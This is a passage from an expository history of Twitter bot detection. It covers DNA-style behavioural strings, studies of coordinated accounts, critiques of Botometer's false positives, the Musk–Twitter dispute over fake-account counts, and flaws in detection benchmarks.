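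*Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes several methods for analysing groups of accounts. SynchroTrap clustered accounts that took the same actions within the same period. Another method looked for groups that repeatedly retweeted together, on the theory that one burst might be innocent but a series of them probably wasn't. Viswanath and colleagues compared the join dates and follower counts of a whole group, such as a restaurant's reviewers, with those of a normal group. Their method could detect tampering with the reviews but could not identify the accounts responsible.

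### Accounts as strings of letters

Cresci's team proposed writing each account's history as a string of letters, by analogy with DNA, and first described the method in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016). In the version from *Social Fingerprinting*, A stands for an original tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet, so the history of an account that tweets, retweets twice and then replies is written as ATTC. The string records the order of the actions, but not when they happened or what the tweets were about.

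Suppose that four accounts have taken ten actions each:

| Account | Actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | ACATTATTAA |
| 2 | TCATTATTAC |
| 3 | AATTATTATC |
| 4 | CACCTACACT |

Every account tweets, replies and retweets, so none of them looks strange alone. The method finds the longest unbroken run of letters that at least two accounts share, then the longest that at least three share, and so on:

- Accounts 1 and 2 share CATTATTA, which has eight letters.
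- Accounts 1, 2 and 3 share ATTATTA, which has seven.
- All four share only TA, which has two.

The run can only stay the same length or get shorter as the group grows. Here it loses one letter when the third account joins and five when the fourth does. The method divides the group at the steepest drop and labels the accounts with the long shared run as bots, in this case accounts 1, 2 and 3.

Real strings are much longer, since the researchers could encode up to 3,200 tweets per account. Among the Rome bots, 400 accounts shared an unbroken run of 774 actions. Among genuine users, the shared runs got shorter quickly as the group grew. In test sets where about half the accounts were bots, the unsupervised method caught 97% of the Rome bots with a precision of 98%, and 86% of the Amazon bots with no false positives.

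These results are partly due to how the researchers labeled the accounts. They had identified the bots by looking for accounts that behaved alike, and then tested a method that looks for the same similarity. The labels for the Amazon group were also shaky. Two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35, compared with 0.82 for the Rome group, and a third person settled their disagreements.

The method also worked less well as bots became rarer. Cresci and colleagues tested it on sets of 5,000 accounts in which the ratio of bots to people ranged from 1% to 10%. They said they mainly intended it for suspicious groups, such as the followers of one account or the people retweeting one hashtag, where bots can be common. For example, about half of the accounts that retweeted the Rome candidate were bots.

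Another of their experiments raises doubt about what the strings measure. They shuffled each bot's actions at random, which should destroy any pattern the bots had followed together. The shared runs got shorter, but the bots still looked very different from people, because most of each bot's actions were of one type, whereas people mixed the three types fairly evenly. Part of the similarity between bots therefore came from each bot repeating one type of action. Two unrelated newspapers whose accounts only post headlines would both have strings made up entirely of As, and the method would find a perfect match.

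### Varying the accounts

An operator can also make its bots less alike. In the example, suppose account 3 adds a reply after its fifth action, so its first ten actions become AATTACTTAT. The longest unbroken run it shares with accounts 1 and 2 falls from seven letters to four. The steepest drop now comes after the second account, so account 3 escapes detection.

One defence is to look for a shared *subsequence*, which may skip letters, instead of an unbroken *substring*. With gaps allowed, accounts 1, 2 and 3 still share ATTATTA despite the extra reply. But the looser measure also makes people look more alike. All four accounts now share ATAT, which is twice as long as the run they shared before. Cresci's review calls the original measure a subsequence, but both papers that introduced the method used substrings, and *Social Fingerprinting* suggested subsequences as a later improvement.

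Cresci and colleagues acknowledged that future bots could evade the substring measure by acting more randomly, but thought that bots with a common goal would still leave traces if there were enough of them. That seems right for a thousand accounts that must all retweet one politician within minutes, but less convincing for 30 accounts that can promote him at different times and in different words, a task that language models later made much easier.

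### 236 detectors and the hope of adversarial training

For his 2020 review, Cresci classified 236 bot detectors published since 2010. In 2018, new group methods outnumbered new single-account methods for the first time. That year, Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for networks that mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. Cresci's count measures what researchers built, which may not be what worked best. He had also developed a group method himself.

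Even with group methods, researchers still designed detectors for a new kind of bot only after it had caused trouble, which left its operators free to act in the meantime. Most machine-learning methods also assume that future accounts will resemble past ones and that nobody is trying to cause errors, and both assumptions fail in bot detection.

Cresci hoped that *adversarial training* would help. In this method, researchers find or create examples that fool a detector, then train the detector on those examples with the correct labels. They can use existing bots that have escaped detection, build new ones, or simulate bots that do not exist yet.

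A *generative adversarial network* can automate the process with two neural networks. The generator produces artificial accounts, and the discriminator classifies accounts as artificial or real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer errors and the generator to cause more of them, so the discriminator practises on artificial accounts that become harder to recognise. Researchers had already used a generator to produce extra training examples for other bot detectors, with some improvement. Cresci wanted to use the discriminator as the detector, which nobody had done for social bots by 2020.

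He acknowledged that researchers didn't yet know how to produce a wide variety of artificial bots or how to tell whether these would resemble future bots. The second problem seems especially serious because a generator can succeed just by imitating ordinary accounts, while a real operator's accounts must also sell a product or promote a candidate. Chao Yang and colleagues had accounted for this by including the spammer's profit in their measure of robustness.

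### Coordination without automation

In their 2016 paper, Cresci and colleagues treated similar behavior across accounts as a proxy for automation. But people can also behave alike, and coordination can mean anything from one operator controlling a thousand accounts to many campaigners agreeing to share the same post.

Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, tested how closely coordination was related to automation. They collected about 11 million tweets from the month before the election and selected the 10,782 users who had retweeted most. They linked users who retweeted the same tweets, giving more weight to obscure tweets than to popular ones because thousands of unconnected users may retweet a party leader. They then removed the weakest links step by step to see which communities stayed connected.

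The most coordinated communities were small groups of activists and political opponents. They included campaigners against a tax known as the loan charge, campaigners for women affected by changes to the state pension age, and accounts attacking Labour over antisemitism. Most of the loan charge campaigners were still connected when only the strongest tenth of the links remained. Supporters of the main parties included a tightly coordinated core surrounded by many loosely connected people.

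Botometer scores were almost unrelated to coordination, although the loan charge group had somewhat higher scores than the others. Errors in the scores could have hidden a weak relationship, but Twitter's suspensions support the same conclusion for at least one group. The more coordinated pension campaigners' accounts were less likely to have been suspended, as one would expect of a genuine protest. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) also found, in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, that coordinated behaviour does not necessarily imply automation.

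Fans cause the same difficulty. Nizzoli and colleagues cite research by Vargas, Emami and Traynor, who tested earlier measures of coordination under realistic conditions and found that the measures could not separate activists and fandoms from inauthentic campaigns. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because it may keep the activists and discard everyone else. When Nizzoli and colleagues applied a threshold that Pacheco's team had used in a similar analysis, only six links remained in the entire network.

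### Is harmful coordination the better target?

Cresci replies that researchers should stop trying to decide whether each account is a bot. He recommends measuring how much accounts coordinate in suspicious ways, whether they belong to bots, cyborgs or paid trolls, and reporting a degree of coordination instead of a yes or no. A campaign needs to reach many people, and it usually needs coordinated accounts to do so, whatever mix of software and staff it uses. Some evidence supports him. Keller and colleagues studied accounts known to have taken part in a disinformation campaign and found that traces of coordination were more informative than the traits of individual accounts.

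Platforms' definitions moved in a similar direction, as Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*. Facebook's 2019 definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour centred on fake accounts. In 2021 the company added "coordinated social harm", which covers networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break its rules and cause harm. Twitter introduced a rule against coordinated harmful activity the same year.

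For a platform that wants to stop manipulation or harassment, deceptive or harmful coordination is a better target than automation. A thousand people who organise to threaten someone can do as much damage as a thousand bots, while an automated earthquake alert does none. A platform can measure how similar accounts are from its own data, but to decide whether coordination is deceptive or harmful, it must know who is involved, what they want and how their actions affect other people. In 2020 Cresci wrote that nobody had yet proposed an automatic way to separate authentic from inauthentic coordination. Mannocci and colleagues, who reviewed 125 papers, still found little agreement on what coordination means.

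Measuring coordination also does not show whether an account that acts alone is a bot. If a single bot runs a fake customer-service account and asks people for their passwords, a detector may have no other accounts to compare it with.

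## 2020–2022: the dispute over people labelled as bots

While some computer scientists began analysing groups of accounts, many social scientists kept scoring accounts one at a time with Botometer. A Google Scholar search for the tool's two names returned 918 results in July 2020 and 1,720 in May 2022. A typical study collected the accounts that had tweeted about a subject, scored them all, and counted every account above a threshold as a bot. Researchers often published the count without checking the flagged accounts or sharing a list of them. Between 2020 and 2022, several critics checked flagged accounts and found that most of those they examined belonged to people.

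### Scoring 4,134 accounts for three months

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer mainly on accounts that a person could classify at a glance. Their human accounts included 516 German members of parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. They used two sets of bots, one of 928 accounts, mostly from Botwiki, a site that collects creative Twitter bots, and one of 27 German-language bots. Most of these bots described themselves as bots. The fifth set was 2,161 accounts from Botometer's training data, which Varol's volunteers had labelled by hand. A program requested a new score for every account each midnight from 3 March to 2 June 2019.

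The AUC over all five sets was 0.85, compared with the 0.94 that Varol and colleagues had reported. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, the upper estimate for Twitter, and calculated precision and recall at two thresholds from published studies. One was a score of 0.76, which Keller and Klinger had used to study the 2017 German election. The other was 0.25 on Botometer's *complete automation probability* (CAP), which combines the score with an assumed share of bots to estimate how likely an account is to be automated.

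| Accounts | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sets | Score of 0.76 | 59% | 20% |
| German politicians and the 928 bots | Score of 0.76 | 24% | 10% |
| All five sets | CAP of 0.25 | 55% | 29% |
| German politicians and the 928 bots | CAP of 0.25 | 30% | 18% |

Even at a threshold as high as 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts were people, and four out of five bots went undetected. The figures in the first row imply that only about 2.5% of people were flagged, but they made up a large share of the flagged accounts because they far outnumbered bots.

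Botometer separated the same 928 bots from American politicians much better (AUC 0.93) than from German politicians (0.77), so the difference must come from the politicians. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser attribute it to language. Consistent with that, the tool's English-language score did worse than its language-independent score at separating German politicians from German bots (0.68 against 0.76), but these figures are imprecise because there were only 27 German bots.

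Two other explanations are possible. Most of the politicians wrongly flagged had hardly tweeted during the test, and Botometer has trouble with inactive accounts. The Americans may have had an unfair advantage. Gallwitz and Kreil found that, at a threshold of 0.5, Botometer flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter in April 2018 but only 0.4% in May 2019. They suspected that the developers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of people.

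The daily scores also moved. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser counted the accounts that were above the threshold on at least one day and below it on at least one other:

| Group | Crossed a score of 0.76 | Crossed a CAP of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| The 928 bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Varol's bots | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Varol's humans | 3.1% | 4.7% |
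| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Scoring the same accounts in March and in May could therefore have produced noticeably different lists of bots, even though the accounts' operators had not changed.

Botometer's developers objected that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts to some degree. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser went back to the 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one plausible case, a woman whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. They still recommended Botometer as one step in an investigation, along with checking a substantial sample of its classifications by hand, repeating the scoring over time, and publishing the IDs of the accounts counted as bots.

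### Who the flagged accounts belonged to

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had picked their own test accounts, so their study did not show how Botometer performed on the accounts that other researchers checked with it. Gallwitz and Kreil tried to find out by examining accounts of the kind that two published studies had counted as bots.

In the first study, Keller and Klinger reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of seven German parties were social bots during the 2017 campaign, which would be about 83,000 accounts. They did not share the list, so Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same Botometer threshold of 0.76. Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers, or 51.8%. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them 109 accounts. They read these accounts' tweets and conversations, looked for odd timing, and checked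 which apps had sent the tweets.

Gallwitz and Kreil found no bots among the accounts. More than a fifth of the accounts had posted only one tweet. One of these belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with one tweet received close to the maximum score. Many other accounts had been inactive for months or years. Six people had let a mobile game post a tweet for them, and a local branch of the Christian Democrats often shared its Facebook and Instagram posts on Twitter.

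Gallwitz and Kreil's sample does not support their conclusion that the best guess for the number of social bots following the parties was zero. Finding no bots in a sample of 109 is compatible with bots making up as much as 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or about 7,300, and nobody checked the accounts that Botometer had classified as human. The fivefold jump since 2017 also suggests that the two lists of flagged accounts differed greatly, so the hand check can't establish how many of Keller and Klinger's original 83,000 were people.

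The second check avoids this problem because Dunn and colleagues, who had studied tweets about vaccines, shared their actual list. Botometer had flagged 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts at a threshold of 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th flagged account, for a sample of 132, but 11 of these no longer existed. They judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be run by people, with no sign of automation. The other five used some automation harmlessly, for example to post job openings in science or to retweet a hashtag about green energy.

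Many of the 116 were people one would expect to tweet about vaccines, including a paediatrician in California, a public health officer in Kampala and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two accounts were on the list because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, and the appeal mentioned the dog's vaccinations. Even if all 11 missing accounts were bots, 88% of the sample would be people.

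Gallwitz and Kreil report that two other teams got similar results when they checked their own data. In a study of arguments about masks, He and colleagues examined 500 accounts and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. Poddar and colleagues, who studied opinions about vaccines, examined 68 flagged accounts and found one that was automated.

Hand checks can also be wrong. In the experiment by Cresci and colleagues, people recognised only 24% of the newer bots, so a convincing bot might have got past Gallwitz and Kreil too. Gallwitz and Kreil also knew that Botometer had flagged every account they checked, and they already doubted the tool. But they often confirmed who owned an account from a hospital's website, a LinkedIn page or photographs, which is much better evidence than a general impression of a profile.

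Gallwitz and Kreil's broadest conclusion was that studies of social bots based on Botometer had "just investigated false positives and artifacts of this approach". That is a reasonable suspicion about studies that counted accounts above a threshold and never checked them, though two samples can't prove it about all of them. They also wrote that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. The accounts that promoted the candidate for mayor of Rome seem to be one, and Cresci and colleagues found them without relying on Botometer.

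### The developers' reply

Yang and colleagues answered critics of the tool in *Botometer 101*, and conceded a good deal. They warned against reading a score as a probability, since it only ranks accounts by how closely they resemble the bots in the training data, and advised anyone who wants a probability to use the CAP. In their example, an account with a score of 0.96 has a CAP of 90%, meaning that nine in ten accounts scoring at least that high are bots. (They call the remaining tenth a false positive rate, but the 90% is a measure of precision.)

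The CAP has its own problem because it assumes that 15% of accounts are bots. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that this figure came from an earlier version of Botometer. The 90% in the example would fall to about 73% if the true share were 5%, and to about 34% if it were 1%.

Yang and colleagues also showed that changing the threshold can reverse a result. They collected 2,000 tweets for each of three *cashtags*, which are labels for tweets about a stock or currency: two for the cryptocurrencies SHIB and FLOKI, and one for Apple's shares. When they counted accounts scoring above 0.5 as likely bots, bots had posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. With a threshold of 0.7, bots had posted a larger share of the Apple tweets. The cryptocurrency accounts had many scores around 0.6, while the Apple accounts had more scores near 1. Both differences were statistically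 significant, so a researcher who tried only one threshold would not have seen the reversal.

They therefore advised researchers to label some accounts from their own data by hand and check whether Botometer works on that data before choosing a threshold. If that takes too much work, they recommended at least repeating the analysis with several thresholds. They also advised scoring accounts soon after collecting the tweets, because Botometer uses an account's latest 200 tweets and the result changes as new ones replace them. In their 2023 handbook chapter, Yang and colleagues wrote that the most accurate option was still to label accounts in the setting being studied and train a new classifier on them.

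This advice addresses the complaints about misread scores and arbitrary thresholds, though it can't correct studies already published. The developers also added 1,374 of Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's accounts to the training data for version 4, which reached an AUC of 0.99 in cross-validation. The addition should help version 4 classify similar accounts, but those 1,374 can no longer serve as an independent test. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought the new version was better overall but still lacked enough training data in other languages.

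Researchers still disagreed about how to use the distribution of scores. Yang and colleagues recommended comparing the whole distribution in two groups, such as people tweeting about an election and a suitable baseline, instead of counting accounts above a cutoff. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already advised against estimating the share of bots from the distribution, because sets of accounts with the same share of bots produced differently shaped distributions. The German politicians in their study would look more automated than the American ones in such a comparison, although all were people. The method works only if the two groups are alike in language, activity and everything else that affects the score, which is hard to ensure without knowing what those factors are.

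Yang and colleagues also accused some unnamed critics of choosing small sets of accounts with high error rates to discredit the whole field. The accusation could apply to some of Gallwitz and Kreil's tests, in which Botometer flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It doesn't apply to the 109 party followers or the 121 vaccine accounts, because Gallwitz and Kreil drew both samples at fixed intervals from all the accounts Botometer had flagged.

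### Other tools and human judgement

Using a second tool may not settle a doubtful case, because it may be designed to detect something else. *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (Varol, 2022) compares Botometer with Bot Sentinel, another public service. Botometer is designed to detect accounts that software controls at least in part. Bot Sentinel is designed to detect deceptive accounts, whether or not they are automated, and also rates accounts on how much they harass others. Bot Sentinel could therefore flag a person who harasses strangers by hand when Botometer would not, and the reverse could happen with an automated earthquake alert.

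The University of Zurich's *Social Bots in the Networked Public Sphere* describes a joint project with the Free University of Berlin to apply three detection methods to political discussions in five Western democracies. Keller and Klinger, whose German study Gallwitz and Kreil had challenged, took part. In 2021 they and two colleagues, Martini and Samula, published a comparison of three methods in five political discussions. Yang and colleagues cite both this comparison and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser when they warn that Botometer may be less accurate on accounts in languages other than English.

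Both sides of the dispute recommended checking accounts by hand, but people's expectations can affect their judgement. In *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021) asked 151 people to judge whether each of 24 Twitter accounts was a person or a social bot, expecting them to suspect accounts with opposing political opinions. A press release from the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021) reported that Democrats tended to suspect Republican content and Republicans Democratic content, and that participants mostly used bot-detection software to confirm what they already thought.

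The evidence was weaker than the press release implies. The effect appeared only in a subgroup of participants who were more familiar with Twitter. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a study of how Twitter users accuse one another of being bots, notes that Wischnewski's team had to reject the hypothesis for their main set. A later article, *Not our kind of crowd!*, supports the general idea with two more datasets from the United States. It reports that partisanship distorted how users imagined bots, how well they identified them, and whether they were willing to interact with them.

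Bot detectors learn from human labels. If volunteers are more likely to call an account a bot when they dislike its politics, a detector trained on their labels can learn the same bias, and its results will then appear to confirm the volunteers' judgement. Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that some of Botometer's training labels had this bias, but they did not measure how many.

### Musk, Twitter and the 5%

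In 2022, a dispute over how to count bots went to court. Elon Musk agreed in April to buy Twitter for $44 billion. In July he tried to withdraw, arguing in part that Twitter had far more fake accounts than it admitted, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. Twitter had told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its *monetizable daily active users* (mDAU), the accounts that logged in on a given day through its website, apps able to show advertisements, or paid products.

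The two sides and their advisers produced very different figures:

| Estimate | Made by | Accounts examined | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Twitter | mDAU | Staff reviewed a random sample, using private data |
| 33% | Musk's team | "Visible" accounts, early July | Botometer |
| 13.7% | Cyabra, before Musk hired it | Accounts on Twitter | Public data |
| 11% and 5.3% | Two firms working for Musk | Accounts on Twitter, early July | Each firm's own analysis |

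#### Different definitions

Twitter and Botometer were counting different things. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Twitter (2022) said its reviewers counted an account as false or spam if it broke any of the company's rules on spam and platform manipulation. They would not count an automated weather service that followed the rules, though Botometer is designed to flag it. They would count a fake supporter account run by hand, which Botometer is designed to pass. The two percentages could therefore differ even if both methods worked perfectly on the same accounts.

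#### Different accounts

The accounts being measured also differed. Musk (2022), in *Defendants' Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiff's Verified Complaint*, defined visible accounts as those that publicly tweet, retweet or like tweets, and estimated that they made up about 30% of mDAU. If a third of these visible accounts were false, false accounts would make up about 10% of mDAU, twice Twitter's figure, even if all the other accounts were genuine.

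The calculation works only if all the visible accounts are part of mDAU. In its reply to the counterclaims, Twitter (2022) objected that Musk's data included accounts outside mDAU and omitted some within it. The objection is serious because a program that posts through Twitter's programming interface, without ever opening the website or an app that shows advertisements, can be highly visible yet not count as a daily user under Twitter's definition. Bots would then be more common among the accounts Musk examined than among the users Twitter reported.

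Varol shows that other choices of population have the same effect. Collecting accounts from the stream of public tweets misses those that never post. Following the links between accounts can find silent ones, but not a group that has no links to anyone else. The mDAU figure leaves out dormant accounts, although some companies sell old accounts for use in campaigns. Only Twitter could count every account, and Varol couldn't find a published total.

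#### The size of the sample

Musk also criticized the size of Twitter's sample, which was 100 accounts a day from about 238 million. This was his weakest argument. Over a quarter, the sample came to about 9,000 accounts. If 5% of them were false, the margin of error from random sampling would be about half a percentage point either way, however many users Twitter had. A larger sample would reduce that margin but would not correct reviewers' mistakes or overly narrow rules. Musk had a stronger complaint that he didn't know how Twitter chose the accounts or what standards the reviewers applied, though Twitter replied that it had explained both.

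#### Private data

According to the letter, several trained reviewers assessed each account separately, and they could see when and how someone had registered it and what contact information they had given. Reviewers can use such data to settle cases that they couldn't settle from a public profile, for example if 50 accounts with different names and photographs all registered with the same phone number. Nobody outside Twitter could see this data, so outsiders couldn't repeat the estimate. On 25 August 2022 the Delaware Court of Chancery (2022) ordered the company to give Musk data on the 9,000 accounts it had reviewed for the last quarter of 2021, but rejected his much broader request as too burdensome.

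Musk's own advisers gave estimates well below the 33%. Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims* (2022) reports that two of them had put the share of fake accounts at 5.3% and 11% in early July. One of these firms, Cyabra, had estimated 13.7% from public data in May, according to the Texas broadcaster KVIA, before repeating the analysis for Musk with the "firehose", Twitter's full stream of public activity. These estimates are closer to Twitter's than to the 33%, though 11% would still be more than double what Twitter had told investors.

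Botometer's own maintainer, Kai-Cheng Yang, said that the 33% figure "doesn't mean anything" and repeated his advice against arbitrary thresholds, according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*. Twitter added that the tool had rated Musk's own account as a likely bot. In Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022), Botometer's developers had already argued that the percentage of bots was the wrong thing to focus on, partly because many accounts mixed the traits of bots and people. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the trial, so the court never decided how many of Twitter's accounts were fake.

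### Who bears the cost of a false positive

When a platform mistakes a person for a bot, that person can lose their account. Twitter told the court that it locked millions of accounts every week because they had failed a check such as a CAPTCHA or phone verification. Most may well have been bots, but a person who can't solve the CAPTCHA or has no phone number is locked out too.

Researchers who mistake people for bots can remove them from the evidence, though the mistake doesn't close anyone's account. Poddar and colleagues used Botometer to exclude bots from a study of human users' opinions. If they had not checked the 68 flagged accounts, they would have discarded the opinions of 67 people, about a tenth of their sample of 675. Whether such a mistake changes a study's conclusion depends on the question. Dunn and colleagues concluded that bots played only a limited part in spreading criticism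 of vaccines, and that still holds if most of the accounts they labelled as bots were people. But the same mistake would make a headline figure such as the 9.9% for the German parties wrong, because the count of bots is itself the finding.

The people mislabelled in such studies seldom find out. For *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Gallwitz and Kreil contacted the three accounts with the highest Botometer scores among the Twitter followers of the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, and all three replied.

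Opponents can discredit a political movement by citing a study, or a score from a website, to claim that its supporters are not real. Yang and colleagues reported that people were already using Botometer this way to attack those they disagreed with. Yoel Roth, then a Twitter executive, said on Twitter's blog that he had checked one set of suspected accounts individually and found none that was automated, fake or part of a Russian campaign. He thought that dismissing opponents as bots dehumanised them.

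Supporters of new movements are probably the most likely to be mistaken for bots. Botometer gave nearly its highest score to any new account that had tweeted once, so a protest that brought many people to Twitter for the first time would have looked more artificial than one organised by experienced users.

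## 2020–2023: what the benchmarks measured and how outside access to data ended

While critics of Botometer were finding people among the accounts it had flagged, new detectors kept scoring almost perfectly on published test data. In 2023 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a reason for the mismatch. In some of the best-known test sets, one or two yes-or-no questions could separate bots from people almost as well as the most complex detectors could, and those questions reflected how researchers had collected the accounts more than how bots behave.

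### How a benchmark is put together

A *benchmark* is a collection of labelled accounts that many researchers use to compare their detectors on the same data. They typically divide it at random, train a detector on one part (often 70%) and test it on another. The test accounts are new to the detector, but they come from the same collection as the training accounts. If the bots in the collection are mostly Italian and the people mostly American, a detector can score well just by recognising Italian.

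The cresci-2017 benchmark comes from the study in which Cresci and colleagues described the accounts that retweeted the candidate in Rome. It combines one group of people with eight groups of bots, including the Rome bots, the purchased fake followers, some of Chao Yang's spammers and accounts that advertised jobs. The researchers labelled the groups in different ways. To find people, they sent Twitter users a simple question, read the replies, and kept the 3,474 accounts that answered.

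Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) built *TwiBot-20* as a more varied collection. They started from well-known accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, then traced follow links outwards for three steps. They collected roughly 230,000 accounts and labelled 11,826 of them. They counted every account verified by Twitter as human. Five paid annotators judged each of the others, and a label stood if four of them agreed. The researchers sent direct messages to the owners of disputed accounts, judged the remaining ones themselves, and discarded those on which they could not agree.

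For the next version, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *TwiBot-22*, collected a million accounts. That was too many to label by hand, so experts labelled 1,000 and software extended the labels to the rest. The team also ran 35 detectors on nine benchmarks, including these three:

| Benchmark | People | Bots | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 3,474 | 10,894 | 98.8% |
| TwiBot-20 | 5,237 | 6,589 | 86.9% |
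| TwiBot-22 | 860,057 | 139,943 | 79.7% |

In the 2021 tests, Botometer's accuracy was 96% on cresci-2017 but 56% on TwiBot-20. Feng's team took the difference as evidence that bots had evolved, but other explanations are possible. Botometer's developers had used bots from cresci-2017 to train it, so the 96% probably came partly from testing it on accounts in its training data. The TwiBot-20 annotators also looked for traits such as unoriginal tweets and links to advertisements, whereas Botometer is meant to detect automation of any kind. The bots in TwiBot-20 tweeted less than people, which Feng's team took as another sign of evolution, but Chu and colleagues had found the same in 2010.

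### Sorting accounts with one question

In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined 11 benchmarks and found 58 papers that had used at least one. They trained small decision trees that classified each account with at most four tests, so that they could see the exact reason for each classification.

On the cresci-2017 benchmark, a decision tree that checked only whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" was right 98% of the time. It classified accounts that had used the word as human and all others as bots. At least one other tree with a single yes-or-no test also reached 98%. The best published detector, a deep neural network that analysed text, was right almost every time.

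The rule works because of where the human accounts came from. *Hybrid Crowdsensing* (Avvenuti, Bellomo and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that gathered eyewitness reports of earthquakes. Between February and May 2015, whenever the US Geological Survey reported an earthquake, the system searched for new tweets that came from near the epicentre or contained words such as "earthquake" or "quake". A classifier removed irrelevant tweets, and the system automatically replied to the rest with questions, such as whether the person had felt the shaking. It contacted about 16,000 people, and more than 3,600 answered.

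The 3,474 people in cresci-2017 came from this project. They had tweeted about an earthquake and were willing to answer a stranger's question about it, so they were not the random sample of human-operated accounts that Cresci and colleagues described in 2017.

Hays and colleagues worked this out by reading some of the accounts, where they could see the automatic questions. An early version of their paper wrongly guessed that the accounts came from a related project by Cresci on earthquakes and social media. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) corrected this, and Hays and colleagues named the right source in the published version. The correction doesn't weaken their finding, because the project that did supply the accounts also looked for people affected by earthquakes.

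The accounts that Lee and colleagues had caught with decoys form part of another popular benchmark, caverlee-2011. A decision tree with at most two questions reached an accuracy of 91% on it, compared with about 99% for the best detector. One important feature was the date on which the account was created. Twitter often suspends spam accounts soon after they are created, so few of those in the benchmark had existed for more than a month before the study began in December 2009. The legitimate users could have joined at any time. A rule based on those dates is useless for an account created in 2020.

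On TwiBot-20, the best single test was whether the account had a verified badge. It was 82% accurate, five percentage points below the best detector. This was partly because the researchers had labelled every verified account as human. Their sampling probably helped too, because they started with famous users, who tend to follow other verified users. The badge test would do much worse today, since Twitter began selling the badge in late 2022.

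On most of the benchmarks, a small decision tree came within five points of the best published accuracy. The largest gap was 22 points, on rtbust-2019, but its makers had identified the bots by suspicious timing in their retweets, and Hays and colleagues did not have the timing data. Accuracy overstated the tree's performance on yang-2013, which had ten people for every bot. The tree was right 96% of the time but missed many of the bots, and its F1 was 19 points below the best.

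### Testing a detector on another team's accounts

If bots were so easy to recognise, a detector trained on one benchmark should also work on the others. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 trees on each benchmark and tested it on each of the others. They used forests because forests can learn more complicated patterns than small trees. The only inputs were how many followers an account had, how many accounts it followed, how many tweets it had posted, and how many user lists included it, because nearly all the benchmarks recorded these numbers.

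The tests measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bots that a detector flags and the share of people that it passes. Guessing scores about 0.5 whatever the mix of bots and people. Most of the random forests did no better than that on another team's benchmark, and a few did considerably worse. A forest that has learned to treat constant tweeting as a sign of a bot will flag people and pass bots on a benchmark where the people tweet often and the bots rarely do.

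Many detectors train on several benchmarks at once, in the hope that together they cover most kinds of bot. To test this, Hays and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time, trained a forest on all the others, and tested it on the one left out:

| Benchmark | Small tree trained and tested on this benchmark | Forest trained on the others |
|---|---|---|
| cresci-2015 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
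| midterm-2018 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| stock-2018 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| yang-2013 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| feedback-2019 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The forests' balanced accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.83 on unseen accounts from the benchmarks they trained on, but in seven of the ten cases little of what they had learned carried over to the benchmark left out. Two of the three exceptions, cresci-2015 and cresci-2017, contain the same 3,351 purchased fake followers, so a forest tested on either one had trained on some of the same bots. Hays and colleagues think similar collection methods explain much of the remaining success.

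Hays and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the one-to-one tests with every feature that each pair of benchmarks had in common, which suggests that the forests didn't fail because they had been given so few features.

### Different bots or different methods of collection?

Another possible explanation is that each benchmark contains a different type of bot. Botometer's developers had allowed for this in version 4 by training a separate classifier for each type and then combining the results.

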